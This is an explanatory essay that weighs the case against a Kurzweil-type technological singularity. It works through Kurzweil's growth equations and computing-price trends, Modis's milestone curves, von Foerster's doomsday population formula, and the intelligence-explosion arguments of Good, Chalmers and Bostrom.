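# Arguments Against a Kurzweil-Type Technological Singularity

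## What the claim is and what its critics deny

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes so quickly that human life afterward bears little resemblance to human life before. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) quotes an early use of the word from 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology. That progress seemed to be leading toward "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could no longer go on in its familiar form.

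The version most people have in mind comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist. "The Six Epochs", the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), describes a future period of change so fast and deep that it permanently transforms human life. Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level by 2029, as measured by a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a person exchanging text messages with a machine cannot tell it from a human being. The singularity would follow around 2045. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) keeps both dates, which are based on long-run trends, above all the falling price of computing power. Between those dates, Kurzweil expects people to start connecting the upper layers of their brains to computers in the cloud, which would extend human minds many millions of times over by 2045. Kurzweil's singularity is therefore a merger of people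 with their machines, whereas many other writers picture machines leaving people behind.

Kurzweil uses "singularity" as a metaphor. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity outgrows every finite limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. Both books say that rates of change will stay finite but become so high that they look like a break in history to anyone with an unenhanced brain. The popular objection that nothing in the physical world grows without limit therefore does not apply to Kurzweil's claim. Sandberg complains that the word has led people to dismiss the whole idea as unphysical on those grounds. Of the nine meanings of "singularity" that Sandberg collects from the literature, infinite progress is the one that few writers, if any, find plausible.

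### Good's explosion and Vinge's horizon

Two older claims are also called the singularity. The British mathematician I. J. Good published one in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The argument depends entirely on machines building better machines, and it uses no trend line and gives no rate of growth. Good also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. That forecast was wrong, but the error does not weaken the argument, which concerns what happens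 after the first such machine is built, whenever that happens.

The other claim is about the limits of prediction. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, expected greater-than-human intelligence to appear between 2005 and 2030 through AI, computer networks, links between brains and computers, or biology. He made this prediction in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He had noticed that other science fiction writers could no longer extrapolate very far and felt "an opaque wall across the future". For Vinge, the singularity is the point where "our models must be discarded", because the minds driving events from then on are beyond human understanding.

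Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted these claims into three schools: accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good and Yudkowsky himself). The mild versions support one another, but the strong versions conflict. For example, extending today's computing trends past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will look like contradicts Vinge, who holds that nobody can see that far. It also contradicts Good, because progress in an intelligence explosion would outpace the old trend.

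Kurzweil's dates have this problem. They leave sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity, and he fills those years with fairly specific predictions. Vinge thought the post-human era might begin within months or even days of the decisive event. Yet Kurzweil also relies on Good's loop. In the 2005 chapter, he imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and working a thousand times faster, who use their abilities to make themselves still more intelligent. Objections to the loop therefore count against Kurzweil too, even though he gets his dates from trends.

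People have since used the term "singularity" even more loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the world was in the singularity, but described the change as one continuous exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. That is much closer to Kurzweil's picture than to Good's or Vinge's.

### The parts of the hypothesis

Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, offers a way to distinguish the versions in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. A singularity hypothesis is the claim that a specified quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will bring about a break in human history. Thorstad takes the quantity to be the general intelligence of self-improving AI systems.

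Each part of the claim could be false on its own, and critics dispute different parts. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) discusses the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts both accelerating change and superhuman intelligence but doesn't think they amount to a break with the past. Chaisson argues that, on a cosmic scale, smarter machines would matter no more than earlier leaps in complexity did.

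It matters which quantity is said to grow. Kurzweil reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when the 2024 book was written as it did in 2005. This is a measurement of price. It does not follow that machines became 11,200 times as intelligent, and it is hard to say what that would mean. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. But when advocates speak of machine intelligence multiplying by the million, Thorstad asks which notion of intelligence makes that true, and whether the same notion supports the conclusions they draw from it.

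### What "accelerating" can mean

Most of the dispute concerns the growth. If a quantity takes ten years to double for the first time, the time it takes to grow a thousandfold depends enormously on the shape of the curve.

| Shape | How the quantity grows | Time for a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | By the same amount every year | Almost 10,000 years |
| Exponential | By the same percentage every year | About 100 years |
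| Doubly exponential | By a percentage that itself grows exponentially (in this example it doubles every ten years) | About 35 years |
| Hyperbolic | Each doubling takes half as long as the one before | Just under 20 years; it passes every finite level before year 20 |
| Logistic (S-curve) | Almost exponentially at first, then levelling off at a ceiling | Never, if the ceiling is lower than that |

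Only the hyperbolic curve reaches a mathematical singularity. The doubly exponential curve soon becomes very steep, but its value is finite on every date. Kurzweil claims exponential and doubly exponential growth. According to the 2005 chapter, the pace of innovation doubles every decade, which would make it about a thousand times as fast after a century. Kurzweil estimates that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. In the chapter's account of information technology, the exponential rate itself also rises because cheaper computing attracts more investment.

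The logistic curve is the natural alternative to the exponential. Sandberg shows how knowledge could follow one if the universe holds only a limited number of useful facts. If X is the amount known and K is the total, knowledge grows at the rate r(K − X)X, where r is a constant. While X is small, K − X barely changes and growth looks exponential. As X approaches K, K − X shrinks towards zero and growth slows towards zero with it. An observer on the early part of the curve could not easily tell it from an exponential.

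According to Thorstad, advocates commonly have in mind machines two or three orders of magnitude (a hundred or a thousand times) more intelligent than people. A thousandfold rise would take almost 350 years if intelligence grew by 2 percent a year, and twenty years if it doubled every two years. Both are exponential growth, which Thorstad notes is accelerating only in a weak sense, because the yearly gain gets bigger but the percentage gain stays the same. Most models of an intelligence explosion therefore assume growth faster than exponential. In one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

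Past acceleration does not guarantee future acceleration. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and models of the period treated the growth as exponential or even hyperbolic. A well-known 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated hyperbolic growth to an infinite population by 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion, and the 2019 United Nations projections, which Thorstad cites, show it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. This example does not prove that AI will follow an S-curve, but it does show that a good fit to past growth does not support the most important part of the forecast, that the growth will last.

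In this debate, a runaway is growth that feeds on itself, so that its percentage rate keeps rising without more outside input. Exponential growth at a steady rate is not a runaway, however fast it is, and neither is growth that speeds up because investors keep spending more.

Kurzweil's forecast does not strictly require a runaway, but one would help a great deal. For a machine equal to one human mind in 2029 to become a million times more intelligent by 2045, its intelligence must double twenty times in sixteen years, or about once every ten months. Kurzweil puts the doubling time of computing power per dollar at about sixteen months, which yields a factor of roughly 4,000 over the same period. This comparison is crude, since computing power is not intelligence and the machine of 2029 might start well ahead of a single brain. Bigger budgets and better software might also make up the difference,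 but budgets cannot multiply forever. If the machines themselves are to supply the missing growth, someone has to show that Good's loop is strong enough.

### What the critics deny

The critics argue that nobody has shown a mechanism that would sustain runaway growth. They do not say that progress will stop, that machines cannot match or surpass people, or that a singularity is impossible. Thorstad says explicitly that the reasons for doubt leave the hypothesis physically possible. They mean that its advocates need a strong argument, which he thinks they have not supplied.

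Thorstad goes further in places, and writes at one point that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". That does not follow from the lack of a demonstrated mechanism, which is only a reason to withhold belief. Disbelief needs positive evidence about how growth in AI behaves, for instance that each further improvement requires more research than the last.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh examines half a dozen arguments against the singularity, which he defines as the hypothesis that machines able to improve themselves will be a tipping point into runaway technological growth. Roman Yampolskiy points out in a reply (2017) that Walsh does not argue that AI will fall short of superhuman intelligence. Yampolskiy goes through Walsh's arguments one by one and reaches similar conclusions, but gives more weight to the chance that a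 singularity will happen.

An older tradition of criticism depends on machines falling short of human intelligence. Thorstad lists the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Lucas among those who denied that artificial systems would reach human-level intelligence any time soon, and in 1993 Vinge addressed similar doubts from the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle. As of late 2026, AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the claim that machines will stay below human level is the weakest premise available for a case against the singularity.

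The two kinds of doubt are easy to confuse, partly because Vinge presented them as one. He imagined that if the singularity were not going to happen, people would see hardware stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. No machine would ever "wake up". The result would look like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. Vinge thus gave readers only two possibilities, runaway progress or stagnation.

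The critics' position lies between that of Dreyfus and Lucas, who denied that machines could match human thought, and that of Good, who predicted an intelligence explosion. Machines could outperform every human researcher and make science several times faster, but progress could then settle at that higher rate because experiments take time, chips and power stations are slow to build, or each discovery makes the next one harder. A great theorem proved by a machine would therefore refute Dreyfus and Lucas but would be little evidence for or against Good's explosion. To assess the explosion, we need to know whether improvements in AI make the next improvements come faster, by how much, and whether the effect would continue if people stopped adding money, chips and electricity.

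## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the historical curves behind it

Kurzweil's dates come from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which he set out at length in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). According to the law, evolution speeds up because each stage supplies better tools for making the next. He applies this to living things as well as machines. For example, DNA gave early life a way to record the results of evolutionary experiments, and computer-aided design helps engineers lay out the next generation of computers.

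Kurzweil accepts that no single technology improves forever. In his account, each method follows an S-curve and flattens as it runs out of potential. Engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still hold a vacuum. Transistors, which work on a different principle, then took over and began their own S-curve. Kurzweil counts five such methods in the history of computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. If each new method starts improving quickly as the old one levels off, computing power can keep growing exponentially even though every method eventually stops improving. Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth method, so in Kurzweil's account its end would not end the overall trend. He also argues that growing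 investment makes that trend speed up.

Critics often object that exponential growth uses up its resources, as rabbits in a new habitat multiply until food and space run out. Kurzweil replies that technological growth draws on human ingenuity and the tools that earlier stages produced, which are not so limited, and he does not expect matter and energy to set a limit in this century. This is a reasonable answer to the argument that growth must stop soon because it must stop eventually. But it gives no reason to expect a new technology to take over each time an old one reaches its limits. Kurzweil bases that expectation on the historical record, which in computing consists of four such replacements.

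The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that a chain of S-curves can itself form an S-curve. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. Both sets of waves add up to one large S-curve with a ceiling.

Modis is less convincing about how near the ceiling is. An S-curve and the exponential it resembles differ by only 15 percent when the S-curve has reached 13 percent of its final height. If no bend is visible yet, the ceiling is therefore at least seven times the present level, but it could be a million times. Modis argues for a factor of 14 at most, because he thinks a process below about a tenth of its final size cannot yet have a serious effect on society. That argument is risky, as his own forecasts show. In 2012, when leading processors had a few billion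 transistors, he expected that number to grow less than eightfold, and some processors now have more than 100 billion. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to pause at 33 percent of the population, but about three quarters of the world's people are now online.

### Kurzweil's equations

The 2001 essay includes a small mathematical model, which Kurzweil tidied up in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to the 2005 book. V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge. He also assumes that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, since engineers use computers to design computers:

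V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

The c's are constants, and dW/dt is the rate at which knowledge grows. Combining the equations gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Anything that grows at a rate proportional to its size grows exponentially, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. The percentage growth rate is constant, so this is not yet the kind of acceleration Kurzweil needs.

He gets the acceleration by adding N, the amount people spend on computing, and assuming that it grows exponentially too, as N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to spending multiplied by computing power:

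dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) W

The percentage growth rate is now c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which rises exponentially, so growth is doubly exponential. If spending doubles every ten years and knowledge starts growing at 10 percent a year, knowledge will be growing at 20 percent a year after ten years and 40 percent after twenty.

All the acceleration in this model comes from N. If spending levels off, knowledge keeps growing at the percentage rate it has reached, which is ordinary exponential growth and not a runaway by the definition used here. Kurzweil would answer that better technology makes the economy grow, which pays for the extra spending. That may be true, but the model doesn't include this link, since N grows at the same rate whatever happens to W.

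The appendix has another route to doubly exponential growth that needs no extra money. Kurzweil adds a term for the benefit of connecting pieces of knowledge to one another, which gives dW/dt = W + W ln W. The percentage growth rate is then 1 + ln W, which rises as knowledge accumulates. This would be runaway growth, but knowledge would stay finite at every date. Kurzweil takes the logarithm from an estimate that a network with n users is worth n log n. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had put the value at n², which Kurzweil considers too high. If Kurzweil had used n² instead, the resulting W² term would make knowledge infinite at a finite date.

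Kurzweil rejected infinite growth in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec about the mathematics of the singularity. In the appendix he finds it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge, given apparently finite resources of matter and energy", and adds that the trends so far match a double exponential. He calls it conservative to treat innovations as adding to computing power, since in practice they multiply one another's effects. But if he built that multiplication into the equations, they would produce the infinity he thinks impossible. He has chosen the form of the model that matches the trend, so the equations are not independent evidence for the law.

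### The price of computing

The best evidence for the trend is the price of computing. Kurzweil plotted 49 well-known calculators and computers from the twentieth century by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 bought. On a chart where steady exponential growth would form a straight line, the points curve upward. The number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. The trend began long before the integrated circuit, so no single invention explains it.

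The trend has also continued through another change of method. Updated versions of the chart cover more than 120 years, and the latest points are all Nvidia graphics processors, which do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. In *We Are Entering the Singularity*, an essay written in the early 2000s and reissued in 2020, Kurzweil expected computers to be massively parallel and inspired by the brain within fifteen or twenty years. He was right that a new method would take over but wrong about the hardware, since he favored three-dimensional circuits made of materials such as carbon nanotubes.

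The acceleration has not survived. The 2001 essay gives a formula that matches the twentieth-century data:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

In this formula, the doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to fourteen months in 2000 and ten and a half months in 2026. Computing power per dollar should therefore have risen about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. Kurzweil reports an 11,200-fold rise for roughly that period, which means a doubling every sixteen months. If either price were wrong by a factor of two, that doubling time would change by only about a month. By Kurzweil's own figures, exponential growth has continued, but the second exponential, the rise in the growth rate itself, has stopped.

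If the percentage growth rate were proportional to spending, as the model assumes, the enormous rise in spending on computing since 2005 should have shortened the doubling time, but it did not. The model has a given effort always producing the same percentage improvement, with no term for improvements getting harder, which Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, called the "complexity brake".

Other critics object to extending the computing trend to other fields. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann accuses believers in the singularity of extrapolating curves without asking what causes them. Moore's law held for decades partly because chip makers adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums to keep up with it. Medicine and brain science have nothing comparable. Nordmann's example is communication between brains and computers. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute,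 and four years later they could send 40. Enthusiasts extrapolated that the method would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann pointed out that it took so much concentration that it was far more tedious than talking, and he argued that a higher bit rate would not fix this. Brain implants have since turned attempted speech into text at 60 to 80 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation, which suggests that the enthusiasts' date was too early but that Nordmann overstated how hard the problem would be to overcome.

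Nordmann also doubts that progress has accelerated at all. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw electric light, cars, airplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power arrive, and child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 percent in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, thinks he has seen much less change. One reader responded with a list of dozens of later inventions, from pocket calculators to satellite navigation. Neither list can probably settle the matter, since the result depends on what each person chose to include.

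### The milestone chart

Kurzweil's evidence for acceleration across all of history has the same problem. A central chart in the 2005 book plots major events, from the early history of life to the computer, by how long ago each happened and how long it was until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, with each step a factor of ten, and the points fall close to a straight line that slopes down toward the present.

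One version uses data that Modis had collected for his own work, and he acknowledges their weaknesses. He had fifteen lists of important events, but only twelve were independent. One list came without dates, so he added them, and another consisted of his own guesses. One source was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Modis pooled 302 events and treated the clusters among them as 28 milestones, which range from the Big Bang and an asteroid collision to the printing press and the internet.

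The straight line may largely result from how people choose events for their lists. If someone picks one event from ten years ago, one from 100 years ago, one from 1,000 years ago and so on, each gap is 90 percent of the age of the older event, and the chart shows a perfectly straight line whatever the events are. A person who made such a list in 1500 would have seen history speeding up toward 1500. Modis concedes that fading memory alone could explain the exponential pattern. He recalls a woman telling him that he should have included Facebook because it was just as important as the internet.

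This bias can't explain all of the apparent acceleration. Roughly two billion years passed between the first cells and the first complex ones, and stone tools changed far more slowly than software does. The chart is decent evidence that change has sped up over the very long run, but it is poor evidence of how quickly change is speeding up now, which a forecast for 2045 depends on.

Taken at face value, the chart also implies the infinite rate of change that Kurzweil rejects. Modis assumes that his milestones are equally important, and defines importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one, so the change is inversely proportional to that time. When he fits an exponential curve to these values, each gap between milestones is a little under half as long as the one before. New milestones were due in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and then every six days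 in 2022, with infinite change less than a year later. This growth is hyperbolic. Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, likewise found that a simple function with a singularity describes Kurzweil's series almost perfectly. Some researchers interpret such a point as the end of acceleration, and one of them, in an interview for Technology Networks' *Have Technological Advances Peaked?*, puts it in 2018.

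Modis prefers a logistic curve, which fits the same data slightly better and puts the next milestones in 2033 and 2078. Twenty years after his original forecast, he reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the milestones on the exponential schedule had appeared. He decides what counts as a milestone, but it is hard to name three or four developments between 2008 and 2021 that rank with the transistor. This counts against Kurzweil's claim that the pace of major shifts doubles every decade.

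The logistic forecast was wrong too. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis accepts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than forecast. He also revised the list, for which ChatGPT supplied 25 of 128 events. In the latest version, *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), the last four gaps are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The exponential requires the gaps to keep halving, and they no longer do, but they are not getting longer either. Modis nevertheless concludes that the complexity of society may have reached its peak. He fits the curve to thirteen milestones, and its peak comes after the thirteenth, so the decline he describes is entirely extrapolated.

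In 2005 Jonathan Huebner, an American physicist, used a different list and found that the rate of innovation had peaked much earlier, in 1873. He took about 7,200 events from a published history of science and technology and divided the rate at which they occurred by world population. *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* singles out the debate between Huebner and Modis in a field with few well-founded studies. Huebner's result depends heavily on dividing by population. World population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so innovation per person could fall by three quarters while the yearly number of innovations still rose. His count also gives a minor device the same weight as the electric motor, and historians may not yet know which recent inventions belong on the list. Huebner's figures do not show that the world is changing more slowly, though they could show that innovation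 takes more people than it used to.

### Von Foerster's population formula

World population offers a cleaner test of how much a good historical fit is worth, because people are easier to count than milestones. For the 1960 forecast of an infinite population, von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people might be an exception, because they can communicate and work together against nature. As the mathematician Sarah Hart explains in *News just in* (2026), people have an advantage over bacteria, which is that they can think. A larger population might therefore grow by a higher percentage. The best fit was:

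N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the population and t is the date. The population becomes infinite when t reaches 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, and each doubling takes about half the remaining time. The underlying equation is almost the same as the W² case in Kurzweil's appendix.

The formula fitted the estimates with a typical error of 7 percent and gave the date to within five and a half years. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The formula remained accurate for decades after they published it.

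| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway between the original paper and its predicted doomsday. Population broke from the predicted curve soon afterward, and Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, dates the break to the 1990s. The predicted doomsday passed uneventfully three weeks ago.

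But the mechanism had failed much earlier. For the formula to hold, population growth had to rise from 1.5 percent a year in 1960 to 3.7 percent in 2000 and 14 percent in 2020. Instead, it peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 percent. For about a quarter of a century, the population total alone seemed to support the formula, even though the growth rate was already falling. Computing power per dollar could mislead people in the same way, since it still looks impressive on a chart even though its growth rate has stopped rising.

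Falling birth rates stopped the growth, not limits on resources, which *End of the world in 2026?* faults the formula for leaving out. According to *On the Use and Abuse of Malthus* (2025), farmers can already grow enough food for the expected peak of about 10.5 billion people. Population surged when death rates fell, and then birth rates fell too. Modis attributes the fall in birth rates to rising living standards, which gave people things they would rather do than have children. In von Foerster's loop, more people produced better technology, which supported more people. The loop broke because prosperous people stopped using their prosperity to raise larger families. A curve fitted to total population can't show whether such a loop will continue, because that depends on every link in it.

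Von Foerster probably would not have been surprised. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that the original paper was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster expected society to find some way to regulate its population.

Fitting a logistic S-curve to world population can be almost as risky as fitting an exponential. Modis finds that population since 1950 follows a logistic curve that is leveling off and reaches about 9 billion by 2040. When he fitted a logistic curve to the past 2,000 years, he got a ceiling of 1,750 billion, give or take 75 percent.

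### Kurzweil's forecasts

Kurzweil deserves credit for making forecasts that people can check, and those about computing have been fairly accurate. In 2001 he expected supercomputers to match his estimate of the brain's capacity, 20 million billion calculations per second, by 2010, and they did so in about 2012. He expected computers to read and understand ordinary documents by the 2010s, and they could do it convincingly a few years later. He also expected $1,000 to buy the capacity of a human brain by about 2023. If his formula was right in 2005, slower growth since then delays this to the end of the decade.

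His forecasts about bodies and everyday devices have been much less accurate. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that by 2019 life expectancy would exceed 100 and computers would mostly project images directly onto the retina. In 2001 he expected robots the size of blood cells to be practical by 2030 and to scan the brain from inside. No such robots are close to practical. Cheap computing helps with all of these, but they also depend on experiments, manufacturing and clinical trials, which have not sped up in the same way.

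Kurzweil's most important forecast is human-level AI by 2029. When he defended his dates in 2002, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, agreed that human-level AI would come but objected to dating it. McCarthy wrote in *The Reality Club* (2002) that the field needed fundamental new ideas, which might take five years or 500. In late 2026 Kurzweil's date looks good, and few predictions made so long ago have come as close. Machines already outdo most experts at some kinds of mathematics and programming, and 2029 may even prove late for a Turing test.

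He was less accurate about how it would happen. In 2001 he thought the most promising route was to scan a human brain in detail and copy its design. Developers instead trained large neural networks on huge amounts of text, without any map of the brain. This approach did need very cheap computing, as Kurzweil predicted, and he also expected machines to learn by reading the world's literature. His success is good evidence that a long trend in the price of computing can help predict when an invention will arrive. It is much weaker evidence for his prediction of a singularity in 2045, because human researchers and engineers produced nearly all of that trend, and his forecast for the years after 2029 depends on what happens when machines take over their work.

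## The argument that smarter machines design smarter machines

If machines take over the work of AI researchers, the main reason to expect a runaway is Good's argument. Good stated it in two sentences, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled in the missing steps. Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, so it can design better machines than any person can.
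3. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it is no better than the best machine people can design.
4. Therefore, the ultraintelligent machine can design a machine better than itself.
5. The new machine can do the same, and so can each of its successors.
6. Therefore, intelligence explodes and leaves people far behind.

Anyone who grants that people could build an ultraintelligent machine should accept the first four steps. The fifth step, that a more intelligent machine is always a better designer, is plausible but not certain. The sixth does not follow from the fifth, because a series can rise at every step and still stay below a fixed limit. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and the percentage gain halves with each generation after that. Each machine is more intelligent than the one that designed it, but none is more than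 about 21 percent more intelligent than the first.

Walsh makes the same point with a series in which each gain is half the one before, so that intelligence never more than doubles. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) replies that some shrinking gains do add up without limit, as in the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + .... That is true, but this sum needs more than 12,000 terms to pass 10 and about 10^43 to pass 100, so an explosion requires gains that shrink much less than these do.

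### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers tried to close this gap with the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10 percent more intelligent than its maker can always design a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the gains do not shrink, and intelligence rises a hundredfold in 49 generations. Chalmers notes that the thesis only has to hold long enough to reach superintelligence, by which he means a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse.

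Chalmers's conclusion is fairly mild, since he expects human-level AI within centuries and allows decades for each later stage. If each new generation took a year, those 49 generations would take about half a century, and growth would be exponential at a steady 10 percent a year. That would transform the world, but it would not be runaway growth. Chalmers expects the steps to get quicker because the machines will run on faster hardware, but this is an extra assumption.

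Chalmers also adds the condition "absent defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their abilities, such as wars, shortages of resources or a decision not to build a successor. He thinks a lack of motivation is the most likely defeater. A critic who expects chips or energy to run short can still accept his argument, because the condition excludes such shortages.

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that their design abilities differed relatively little, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad has two objections. The first is that the comparison covers only one moment, at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Critics can agree that a small advantage in ability made a large difference in the 1940s and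 still doubt that it will do so after dozens of rounds of improvement.

Second, Chalmers has switched from intelligence to design skill. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer. Chalmers could restate the thesis so that it concerns design skill alone, but then the example doesn't fit, because Turing's machines could not design anything. It is also not obvious that the gap in design skill between Turing and an average person was small, and Turing's achievements suggest that it was enormous.

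Both objections succeed. They show that the example gives almost no support to the thesis, though they don't show that the thesis is false. Better evidence would come from machines that help design their successors, which did not exist in 2010 but do now.

Chalmers reports a parody of Good's argument in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries. A teacher in one of his audiences asked him to imagine a "superteacher" who is better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Training teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and that the capacity of the human brain sets a limit in any case. Software has no such fixed limit, so AI may be different,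 but that has to be established separately. Chalmers was disappointed that none of the commentators focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the prospects for a singularity might depend largely on it.

### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's argument puts the same question in a form that is easier to calculate with. In Thorstad's summary, it uses a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

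Optimization power is the design effort, adjusted for quality, that goes into improving the machine. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. The equation is true more or less by definition, so the argument depends on how the two quantities change as the machine improves.

Bostrom's example of an explosion combines two assumptions. The machine adds design effort in proportion to its intelligence, I, on top of a constant effort, c, from people. Recalcitrance is 1/I, so each improvement makes the next one easier. Dividing the effort by the recalcitrance gives:

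dI/dt = (c + I) × I

While the machine contributes almost nothing, intelligence grows at a rate close to cI, which is ordinary exponential growth. Bostrom sets the doubling time at that stage to 18 months. The percentage growth rate, c + I, rises with I, and intelligence becomes infinite 18 months after the machine's contribution first equals that of the people.

The argument depends mostly on its assumption about recalcitrance. In the table, only the behavior of recalcitrance changes, and everything else, including the starting speed, stays the same.

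| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Time for the first doubling | Time for a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion (Bostrom's example) | 7.5 months | Just under 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | About 13 years |
| Rises in proportion | 15 months | About 2,100 years |

The first doublings differ by only a factor of two, but one version reaches infinity and another takes about 2,000 years. Rapid progress when machines begin to help design themselves is therefore poor evidence of what will happen later.

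Bostrom's reason for expecting recalcitrance to fall is Moore's law. If the capacity of a system doubles every 18 months while people put in roughly the same effort, each additional unit of capacity must take less effort than the last. Thorstad replies that the doubling was in hardware capacity, not intelligence, and that the effort was far from constant, since by 2014 each doubling took about eighteen times as much research as in 1971.

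Bostrom also describes five ways recalcitrance could be low. Engineers who had copied a human brain into a computer could simplify the copy and make it run faster. They could give a machine much more to read, such as the Library of Congress, or run it on better hardware. A single clever insight might complete an otherwise finished design. A machine's general reasoning might also become good enough for it to take over its own improvement. Thorstad accepts that the first three are plausible but points out that they show only that improvement is possible, not that it would continue through many rounds. He thinks the other two merely restate the hope of an explosion.

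Developers have since come close to testing the reading example by training language models on vast amounts of text, and the models gained far more from it than most people expected. Thorstad played down this route because humanity already has the Library of Congress and its contents have helped us only to a limited extent. That underrates what a single system can do after absorbing so many fields. But the gains came over several years, as developers built larger models, and most of the benefit of a library comes from the first reading. After that, developers had to find other methods. This fits Thorstad's main point that a large improvement from one source need not lead to another.

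### Speed, thresholds and self-design

Walsh questions the fifth step of Good's argument, that each machine can improve on itself. He disputes, among other things, the idea that machines will outdo people because circuits are faster than brain cells. Using an example from Vinge, he argues that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy answers that nobody has tried the experiment. He suggests that a dog might learn to play decent chess with thousands of years of training, just as a processor that is too slow to recognize live speech can do so when it runs faster.

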